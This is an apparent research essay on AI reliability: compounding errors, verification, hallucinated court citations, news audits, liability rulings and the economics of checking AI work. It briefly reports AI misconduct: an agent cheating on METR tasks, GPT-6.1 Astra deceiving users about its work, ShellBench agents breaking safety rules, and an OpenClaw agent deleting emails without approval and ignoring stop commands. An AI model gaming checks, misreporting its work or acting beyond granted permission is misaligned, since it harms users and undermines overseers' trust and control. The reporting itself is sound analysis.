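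Mathematics has the best checks for errors. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. If every error had been fatal, the chance of success would have been effectively zero. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who deserves credit for the method, but their dispute does not affect the proof's correctness.

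A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier lines and accepted axioms. However many false lemmas the agents hallucinate, the checker rejects them, and other agents can build on the lemmas that pass. With many agents, even a low success rate is enough. If each independent attempt at a lemma has a 1% chance of working, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. People still have to read the theorem to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof.

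For this to work, the checker must be sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right and the checker accepts one wrong attempt in 1,000. About ten wrong answers pass for every right one, so only 9% of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts would not improve that share. Most automatic checks outside mathematics are unsound to some degree. A program can pass its tests and still be faulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows that an agent can pass a check without doing the work.

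The Navier–Stokes proof refutes the strong form of LeCun's argument, that systems built on language models must fail at long tasks because their errors compound. It does not refute a weaker form. The models still made errors, and the system succeeded because something other than a language model decided which steps to keep.

### Work without a quick check

Much professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. It may take a year to find out whether a research plan was good, and two experienced editors can disagree about a chapter. An agent can review its own work, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. An expert's review is better but takes time, so it tends to come late. The last row of the table shows how much can be lost when checks come late.

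METR's recent tests show this difference. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could do some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could do. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, specifically on tasks whose results can be verified.

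For its November update, METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One bad choice of what to measure can ruin a test even if the agent carries out every later step perfectly, so these failures may have little to do with the number of steps.

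Training probably widens the gap, because a program can cheaply score huge numbers of attempts at code or mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Epoch AI's own work is an example of such tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

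Agents are nevertheless improving quickly on tasks that people grade. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

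If LeCun's formula described these projects, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that the error rate per step had fallen by about three quarters, however many steps a project has. For 100 steps, it would have fallen from 3.6% to 0.9%. That improvement is large but not mysterious, and another of the same size would raise the score to about 81%. The formula is only a rough guide, since a client can reject a design for looking dull even if no particular step contains an error. A client who hired Fable 5.2 today would still get a substandard result more often than not, and would have to check the work closely to know whether it was good enough.

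### Tracing errors through a task

Researchers can't distinguish between the explanations using final scores alone, so they need to trace errors through the work. They could give strong agents jobs with natural checkpoints, such as preparing a company's monthly accounts, where each account must agree with a bank statement. Each job would have a short version and a longer one with an identical first half, as in Zhao's experiment. Running each version several times would show whether the same steps fail more often in the longer job, and whether the agent fails at random or always in the same place.

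The researchers would then plant one realistic error midway through some of the runs, such as a payment entered twice, and record how often the agent found and fixed it before the end. Some agents would have an automatic check against the bank statements, others would only have time to review their own work, and a third group would start fresh from a verified midpoint. Comparing the last two groups would show how much an agent's own history worsens its performance.

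They should repeat the experiment on work that needs judgement, such as planning a market study, by planting a flawed assumption and having experts grade each stage. If agents with time for review failed to fix most planted errors in both kinds of work, LeCun's argument would describe them well, and long tasks would stay unreliable wherever there was no outside check. If the agents fixed nearly all the errors in the accounts but few in the market study, the main obstacle would be recognising mistakes, and longer jobs would become safe only as fast as people found ways to check them. If the agents fixed most errors in both, compounding would no longer be a good reason to doubt them on long tasks.

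## Harm from false answers and lost context in everyday use

False answers from language models have lost people money, wasted their time and damaged their reputations, but nobody knows how often. Courts, reporters and incident databases record failures that somebody noticed. They rarely record how many times people used a model without trouble, or how often people would have made a similar mistake unaided. Audits, in which testers put set questions to a chatbot, produce error rates but don't show whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

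### Court filings

The best public record of false answers comes from law, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations and courts publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

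A well-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, his lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document that cited at least six non-existent decisions, with quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

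The judge punished them both for the original filing and for misleading the court after the problem came to light. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, likewise fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations in a brief and for evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). In both cases a model invented the material, but a search for the first citation would have exposed it.

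A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing side and the court. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who make them still win because they were right about the law.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that some entries are only suspected AI mistakes. The shares also don't show what people would have done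 without AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might otherwise have filed a weaker argument, or none.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, but the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. His database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. The last figure is certainly too low, partly because the quarter is not over. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 700 decisions date from that period. Many of the additions must be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

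Even so, the fall in cases may understate the improvement, because more lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, but if the number had doubled between the first and third quarters, the rate per filing would have fallen by 59%, compared with 19% for the raw counts. Courts and opposing lawyers also now have software that looks for invented citations, which could have inflated the earlier rise in cases and makes a later fall more convincing.

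Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers who have read about the fines may also be checking more carefully. Another possible explanation is that the errors have become harder to spot. A court clerk can tell in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to tell that it doesn't support the argument. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstated law. Web search shifted the errors in the same direction on HalluHard.

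Specialised legal research tools also hallucinated when Magesh and colleagues tested them in 2024, even though these tools retrieve real legal documents before answering. They did so at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates covered answers that were wrong or cited a source that did not support them. The products have since changed, so the figures are out of date.

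Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem, but still calls it significant. Both judgements are reasonable. A few thousand decisions are a tiny share of those made by the world's courts, but the count leaves out every error that nobody caught, and a single error can cause someone to lose a home or a custody case.

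### Answers about news and public life

Audits of AI answers about public information count all the answers checked, so they can give an error rate, which court cases cannot. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The study used 30 core questions about the news, according to Radiodays Europe, and the journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

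At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 31% had seriously deficient sourcing, with attributions that were missing, misleading or wrong. The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, though that also includes outdated information. Reports that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time therefore overstate the finding, because a true answer could still be counted as a problem for its sourcing.

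Gemini raised the average a great deal. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The BBC's part of the results showed some improvement on a study it had published earlier in 2025. All the models behind these products are now old, so the audit is better evidence of the answers people got in mid-2025 than of those they get today.

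More recent tests are less discouraging, but they measure different things. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

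Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an error can look harmless in an audit but still matter to the person asking. For example, a patient in Wales might expect to pay a prescription charge that applies only in England.

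The daily repetition is the most useful part of Full Fact's design, because a single test would miss changes in a chatbot's answers from one day to the next. The study can identify types of failure, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

Neither audit compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, made that comparison by putting 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Each question assumed something false that Russia, China or Iran had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

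Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. On this kind of question, someone who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would probably have been better informed. The result may not extend to local news or health, where a chatbot may have no published correction to find.

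### Medicine, consulting and scientific publishing

One of the best comparisons with human error comes from medicine. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns the clinician if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records for mistakes.

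Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The model behind it could hallucinate, and some of its warnings may have been wrong. But the count covers all errors in the care patients received, whatever their cause, so it is more informative about harm than a count of the model's false statements. Because clinicians stayed in charge and could ignore a bad warning, the result doesn't apply to a patient alone with a chatbot, who may not recognise one. The researchers did not find a clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

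The best-known case in consulting is a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That limits the direct harm, although a reader might reasonably wonder how much the recommendations had relied on the missing evidence.

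Invented references have also got through peer review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them, or about 1% of the papers. If the papers averaged 40 references, roughly one reference in 2,000 was fake. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but others can check whether a cited paper exists. As with Deloitte's report, a false reference does not make the results wrong, but it wastes the time of readers who look for the source and suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it.

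### When an agent loses an instruction

Documented harm from lost context is much rarer than documented harm from false answers. The clearest public case occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a small computer at home. Yue had told it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing without approval. According to Yue's explanation of what went wrong, which Willison reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out the original instruction.

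The agent then began deleting old email. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop several times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Results on the test inbox had been falsely reassuring for weeks, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune, because that inbox was too small to fill the context window. To find out whether an agent will remember a rule, a user needs to test it on a job at least as large as the real one.

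Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agents deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. All three accounts rely on Yue's posts, and no outside investigator seems to have examined the agent's logs.

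Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. She sent those messages after the deletions had started, so a summary written earlier could not have left them out. The program may not have passed them to the model until the current task was finished, or the model may have received them but not acted on them, as happened in the tests with facts in the agents' context windows. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but did not know whether she had missed one.

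This case shows that the context window is a bad place to keep a safety rule, though a single case can't show how often compaction loses an important instruction. If the email program had required a click from Yue before deleting anything, the agent could have lost the rule without doing any damage. Read-only access would have worked too, since the job was only to make suggestions. These precautions don't require a model with a better memory, but they make an agent less convenient, which is presumably why people skip them.

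### Who has to answer for a false statement

Courts have had little difficulty deciding cases about lawyers who file invented citations, because lawyers are responsible for what they file, whatever software helped write it. Courts disagree more about whether companies are responsible for false statements that their chatbots or search engines make directly to the public.

A Munich court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about an AI overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). When somebody searched for the publisher's name and the German word for a scam, the overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also described subscription traps and linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. According to PPC Land, the first source cited in the overview was a law firm's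 article that never mentioned the publisher.

German law had treated search engines as intermediaries, which are liable only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that an overview is Google's own statement, for three reasons:

1. The overview used its own words and structure, and opened by answering "Yes".
2. It made claims that appeared in none of the pages it linked to.
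3. If Google were not liable, the victim would have nobody to sue, because the websites had not made the false claims.

Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court replied that a casual reader may accept a complete answer without checking it, and that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, since an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody held it. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. The court banned most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but rejected two of the publishers' claims. Security Management reports that Google will appeal.

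Four days later a Berlin court reached a different conclusion. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries of perfume imitations, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers this approach and warns that the Munich rule could lead companies to suppress too much. But both results might stand because the cases differ. The Munich publishers complained of damaging falsehoods that were in none of the sources, whereas the Berlin claimant objected to what it saw as Google's commercial use of its brands.

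Other German courts have moved towards liability. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up in 2025, and that a 2026 ruling from Hamm can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle much of the disagreement.

In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements generated by Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, including false accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

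A public figure suing for defamation in the US normally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is hard to apply to a model because no editor approves each sentence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual argument that Google deliberately built bias into the system, a claim that came from the chatbot itself. The judge would not discount the theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence, but a chatbot's description of its own programming could easily be another hallucination.

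People can also use EU data protection law, which doesn't require them to prove damage to their reputation. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Article 16 gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. The privacy group noyb used these rules in a 2024 complaint about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person.

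A language model has no database entry for its operator to correct, and the wrong date may be a new guess each time, as with Adam Kalai's birthday. The operator can add a filter, make the model look the date up, or train a later version to abstain. A second complaint from noyb, in 2025, concerned a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough in such a case, because it would not tell a neighbour which parts were false.

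### Measuring the net effect

The harm from an error depends on whether somebody catches it. Suppose a model gets 4% of a firm's routine answers wrong and staff catch half of these errors, while employees working without it get 5% wrong and their colleagues catch 80%. The model is more accurate, but 2% of its answers reach clients with errors, compared with 1% of the employees' answers. If staff learned to catch 80% of the model's errors too, its figure would fall to 0.8%. Fluent, confident prose makes errors harder to catch, so hallucination rates alone are not enough to determine whether a tool does more harm than the person it assists.

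A court could draw a random sample of filings and check whether each cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for. If filers had to disclose their use of AI, the court could compare error rates with and without it, separately for lawyers and for people representing themselves. It should also check filings from before 2022 to see how often lawyers misquoted cases without AI. If serious errors affected 1% of ordinary filings and 1.5% of AI-assisted ones, the court would need about 7,700 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

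Such a comparison would still mix the effect of AI with differences between the people who choose to use it. A trial could avoid this by giving a research tool to randomly chosen legal aid offices and following their cases. It would need to count both the errors and the clients the offices could not otherwise have helped, because an office that takes on a third more people at the same error rate also makes a third more mistakes. The Nairobi study comes closest to this approach, and a version that followed patients for longer could show whether fewer errors led to better health.

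Companies that run agents already have most of the relevant data in their logs. They could publish how many long tasks their agents ran, how many of those tasks went through compaction, and how often an agent then broke a rule the user had set at the start. The logs would also show how many of those actions the user could undo. Employers could compare the results with how often human assistants delete the wrong files, though very few employers have collected that data.

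## Have the limits slowed deployment?

Hallucination and weak memory have slowed the use of AI in some kinds of work, but more than a billion people now use it. Companies have also released agents that can read a user's email and make purchases, even though both problems persist.

People often conflate three claims: that the limits reduce AI use, that they reduce what AI adds to the economy, and that they keep it out of roles where mistakes are dangerous. There is fair evidence that the limits steer people away from certain tasks. Their effect on the economy is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise slow-moving organisations, while Patel blames missing abilities, and either would produce much the same economic figures. The claim about dangerous roles has the least support.

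### The cost of checking

A model saves time in producing a piece of work, but then somebody has to check the work or accept the risk of a mistake. Using the model pays if

*S* > min(*C*, *p* × *L*)

- *S* is the value of the time saved.
- *C* is the cost of checking the work.
- *p* is the chance that unchecked work contains a serious error.
- *L* is what such an error costs.

Suppose a worker's time costs $1 a minute and the model makes a serious error in 10% of cases. Writing up an internal meeting takes 20 minutes by hand and two with the model. Finding cases to cite in a court filing takes two hours by hand and ten minutes with the model.

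| | Meeting notes | Court citations |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $18 | $110 |
| Cost of checking | $8 | $90 |
| Cost of an error | $15 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of errors if nobody checks | $1.50 | $500 |
| Cheaper choice | don't check | check |
| Net gain from using the model | $16.50 | $20 |

The error rate is the same, but the note-taker loses almost none of the time saved, while the lawyer loses more than four fifths of it. If checking took the lawyer two hours, doing the work by hand would be better.

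A more accurate model may not help the lawyer at first. Halving the error rate to 5% lowers the expected cost of unchecked errors to $250, which is still far more than the $90 cost of checking. Skipping the check becomes cheaper only when the error rate falls below 1.8%. Demanding work may therefore benefit little from years of progress and then a great deal from one more small improvement. But a firm that stopped checking at an error rate of 1% would still file false citations in one case out of a hundred, even though it would save money on average.

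The example assumes that the check catches every error and that the lawyer makes none when working alone. If the check misses a fifth of the errors, 2% of filings still go wrong. This costs an average of $100 across all filings, which turns the gain of $20 into a loss of $80. But if the lawyer also gets 2% of filings wrong without the model, the two costs cancel out and the gain is $20 again.

Weak memory adds to the user's work. If the model keeps no notes, the user has to check the hundredth filing as carefully as the first and may have to explain the client's preferences each time. Ten minutes of explanation per filing would halve the time the lawyer saves.

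METR measured some of these effects in a controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Without that 9% they would still have been about 8% slower than without AI, so review and cleanup explain only part of the delay. The tools are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about today's coding agents. The trial is still a useful warning about surveys, because the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

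### The MIT report on stalled projects

In August 2025 many news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. According to Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), the figure unsettled investors and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

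NANDA found that 60% of the organisations in its sample had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. It counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. NANDA blamed the low success rate on a "learning gap", meaning that most of the tools did not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time.

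A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool preferred ChatGPT for first drafts. The lawyer trusted neither tool with sensitive contracts, in ChatGPT's case because it repeated its mistakes and didn't retain clients' preferences. When other users were asked whether they would give a task to AI or to a junior colleague, 70% chose AI for drafting emails and 65% for basic analysis, but they preferred people by nine to one for complex, long-term work. This is roughly the division we would expect if people were weighing the harm from errors against the effort of checking.

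Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has criticised the 95% figure. Four fifths of the organisations never ran a pilot, so they could not have had one fail. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. The bar for success was also high. A project had to show its effect within six months, and breaking even counted as failure.

The sample was also small. Kahn wrote that NANDA had interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees, but Wiblin points out that the report lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents two or three organisations. With three out of 52, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

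Wiblin's last objection is that the report's four authors all worked on AI agents. The report recommends agents with persistent memory as the remedy and names NANDA's own project as a way to build them. That is a reason to be cautious about how much weight the authors gave to complaints like the lawyer's, though it doesn't make the lawyer's complaint false.

Kahn drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same report. He took the learning gap to mean that people and organisations had not learned to use the tools well, and concluded that the technology was not the problem. The report's text doesn't support that reading of the term, but its ranking of obstacles gives him some support. Users and executives most often reported resistance to adopting new tools, followed by concern about model quality. The report therefore documents a real complaint about memory but doesn't establish how many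 projects that complaint stopped.

The consultancy ISG reported a much higher success rate in *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025). It found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, double the share in 2024. ISG counted individual uses that companies had already made a priority, whereas NANDA counted organisations, including those that had tried nothing. The two percentages are compatible because much of the gap comes from this difference in what they counted.

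### What companies report

Inaccuracy is the harm from AI that companies report most often. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 51% of respondents reported at least one bad consequence from AI, and 30% reported one from inaccuracy, according to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*. Around the turn of the year, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. In its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), 74% of them called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity.

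Fewer respondents blamed the technology's limits for holding back agents. Nearly two thirds named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using agents fully, well ahead of technical limitations or uncertainty about regulation. But "risk" is a broad term, and a manager who fears that an agent will pay the wrong supplier might choose that answer whether the likely cause is a hacker, a hallucinated account number or a lost instruction. The answer therefore probably includes some of the effect of unreliability, though the survey doesn't measure how much.

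These worries have not stopped large companies from deploying agents. In McKinsey's latest general survey, which covered 1,719 people in May and June, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also reports that about a fifth of organisations had limited their use of AI because of running costs. Making a model check its work more thoroughly would add to those costs.

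Coding agents have spread furthest at large companies, where 31% of respondents said they were scaling them up. Across companies of all sizes, 32% had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with these agents. Programmers can check much of what a model writes quickly by running automatic tests. The early success of AI in programming therefore fits the idea that AI is adopted sooner where its output is easier to check, although programmers also tend to adopt new software sooner than most people.

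Official statistics show slower but steady growth. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

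These percentages count all firms equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the recent average was 40.7%, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting firms by employment raises the figure for the turn of the year from 18% to 32%. People may also use AI at work even if their employer has not adopted it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

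Most firms with no plans to use AI say that it does not apply to what they do, rather than citing its errors. Maggie Smith, of the North Carolina Department of Commerce, found this pattern in her state when she analysed responses to the bureau's questions, and the state's results closely track the national ones. A roofing company might say AI does not apply to its work because nobody there has thought about it, or because the owner once asked a chatbot for a quote and got a useless answer. To distinguish these cases, the bureau would have to ask firms whether they had ever tried AI, and ask those that gave it up why they stopped.

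### Professional rules and insurance

Lawyers have to check a model's work even when skipping the check would save money. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, but leaves the lawyer responsible for the result. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. Courts can punish invented citations without such a rule. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule in 2023, dropped it the next year, and still imposed a fine for invented citations in February 2026.

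Such duties let lawyers use AI but limit how much they gain from it. In the example above, checking would not be worth its cost if the model's error rate were 1%. A lawyer who has to check anyway would still gain only $20 per filing, however accurate the model became, unless checking got faster.

Insurers can have a similar effect. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover by using wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policies for them. Suppose a business has the same costs and error rate as the lawyer, and its insurer pays 90% of any loss. Unchecked errors then cost the business an average of $50 per task, less than the $90 for checking, so it has a reason not to check. If the insurer excludes AI, the business bears the full $500 and checking becomes worthwhile. But the wording is optional, and its existence doesn't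 show how many businesses have lost cover or changed their plans.

### Agents with access to email and money

Three large AI companies introduced personal agents in the autumn of 2026. Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026) reported that Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI presented Dots at the end of that month, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of the transactions the agent makes. CNA's "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy" (October 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in about six weeks.

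A Dot is an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a lower price on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In an early test, the journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment and drafted an email to a lawyer.

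These products arrived while agents still failed often. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks with messy files and conflicting data sources. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. OpenAI had said at the launch that Dots would use this model, but the finished product may do better or worse than the model did in the test.

A failure rate of more than a third is tolerable if the failures do little harm and are easy to see. If a Dot looks for a better internet deal and finds nothing, the user loses very little. Failures that leave the result looking correct are more worrying. ShellBench also graded safety, and EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 otherwise correct runs, about one in ten. A user who checked only whether the job was done would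 have missed all of these failures, some of which involved recommendations about simulated payments.

OpenAI at first limited Dots largely to expensive subscriptions, for stated reasons that had little to do with hallucination or the lack of persistent memory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and attributed the change to greater efficiency.

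Unreliability helped stop one release. The day before it presented its AI agent Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI still went ahead with Dots, and its executives reassured users that the product would instead use the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

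OpenAI also built checks into Dots. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), the user must approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan after seeing the items, the total and the chosen card. Neither the shop nor the Dot receives the real card number.

Approval takes a few seconds, but it covers only what is on the screen. If a Dot misreads a contract and recommends an internet plan whose price doubles after three months, the first payment will look right. The user could catch the mistake only by reading the contract, which is the work they used a Dot to avoid. People may also stop reading the screen after fifty correct purchases.

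### Use, economic effect and dangerous roles

The data support a narrow version of the claim that the limits slow use. People readily give models emails and first drafts but withhold sensitive contracts, and programmers, who can easily test a model's work, delegate the most. But total use keeps rising, and most firms that don't use AI say it is irrelevant to them. A large employer could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen teams a model that hallucinates much less, at the same price and speed, and recording which tasks they start to give it. If they mostly added high-stakes tasks, this would show that hallucination had deterred them from using models for such work.

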